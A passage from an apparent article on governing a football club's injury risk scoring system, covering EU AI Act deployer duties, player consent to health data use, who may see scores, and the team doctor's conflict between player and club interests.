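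If the score is high-risk, Article 26 will require a club to tell players and their representatives before it starts using the system. The club will also have to tell players that it uses the system to help make decisions about them, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A club could do all of this now.

### Consent and access

European data protection law gives health data extra protection, and an injury risk score based on past injuries is probably health data. Consent is one possible legal basis for using it, but only if the athlete gives it freely. Consent may not be free when the person asking for it also picks the team, because a player who expects to lose a starting place for refusing doesn't have a free choice. A club therefore needs legal advice on whether it has a different basis, and should explain the system to players in either case.

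Players may accept monitoring for injury prevention but not for contract negotiations, so a single agreement to "performance monitoring" is too broad. The club should name each use, say who will see the score and what happens to the data when a player leaves, and promise not to add new uses without asking.

The law doesn't provide a simple list of who may see an injury score. A cautious club could use these limits, unless national law requires stricter ones:

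| Person | What they see |
|---|---|
| Player | The score, the list of factors, their own data and how staff used them |
| Doctor and physiotherapist | The same |
| Coach | What the player can safely do today, plus the risk and trend if the player agrees |
| Staff who negotiate contracts and transfers | No individual scores |

Coaches don't need a player's answers about mood or sleep to plan a session. Keeping these answers with the medical staff also protects the quality of the data. McCall and colleagues note that some athletes hide the truth for fear of punishment, and a lower contract offer would be a severe punishment.

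A weekly score is also poor evidence for a contract decision. If a player's risk is 4% in each of 40 weeks, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one muscle injury in the season is about 80%. If the risk in one of those weeks is 12% instead, the chance rises to about 82%. A longer history of injuries may tell a club more, and the club can review that history without a daily risk score.

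### The team doctor's two duties

The team doctor treats the player but works for the club, and a risk score can bring these duties into conflict. The doctor may face pressure to clear a player for an important match despite a high risk score, or to use the score as a medical reason for dropping someone the coach no longer wants.

The decision threshold can also differ between the player and the club. If a lighter session reduces the injury risk by only 10%, the club's threshold is 15%, as before, and it would keep the footballer's session as planned at a risk of 12%. But the player's contract ends in the summer, and an injury could ruin the chance of a new one. If the player considers that as bad as losing 40 days instead of 20, the player's threshold halves to 7.5%, and a lighter session makes sense. The player could also be less willing than the club to accept a lighter session, for example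 if the player earns a bonus for each appearance.

Both sides accept the same score, so a more accurate model or a clearer explanation wouldn't resolve this disagreement. In the Toronto framework, the patient or family sets the goals of care, and the doctor weighs the risk against them. A team doctor can do something similar by telling the player the risk, what is known about the benefit of lighter training, and what the club wants. The player can then take part in the decision instead of receiving one based only on the club's costs.

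The club should put the doctor's authority in writing before a disagreement arises. The coach can leave out a fit player for tactical reasons, but shouldn't be able to present that choice as medical advice or overrule the doctor's judgment that a player is unfit. The doctor's pay and contract renewal shouldn't depend on how many players are available each week. When the doctor and coach disagree about a score, the record should show who decided and why, and the player should be able to read it.
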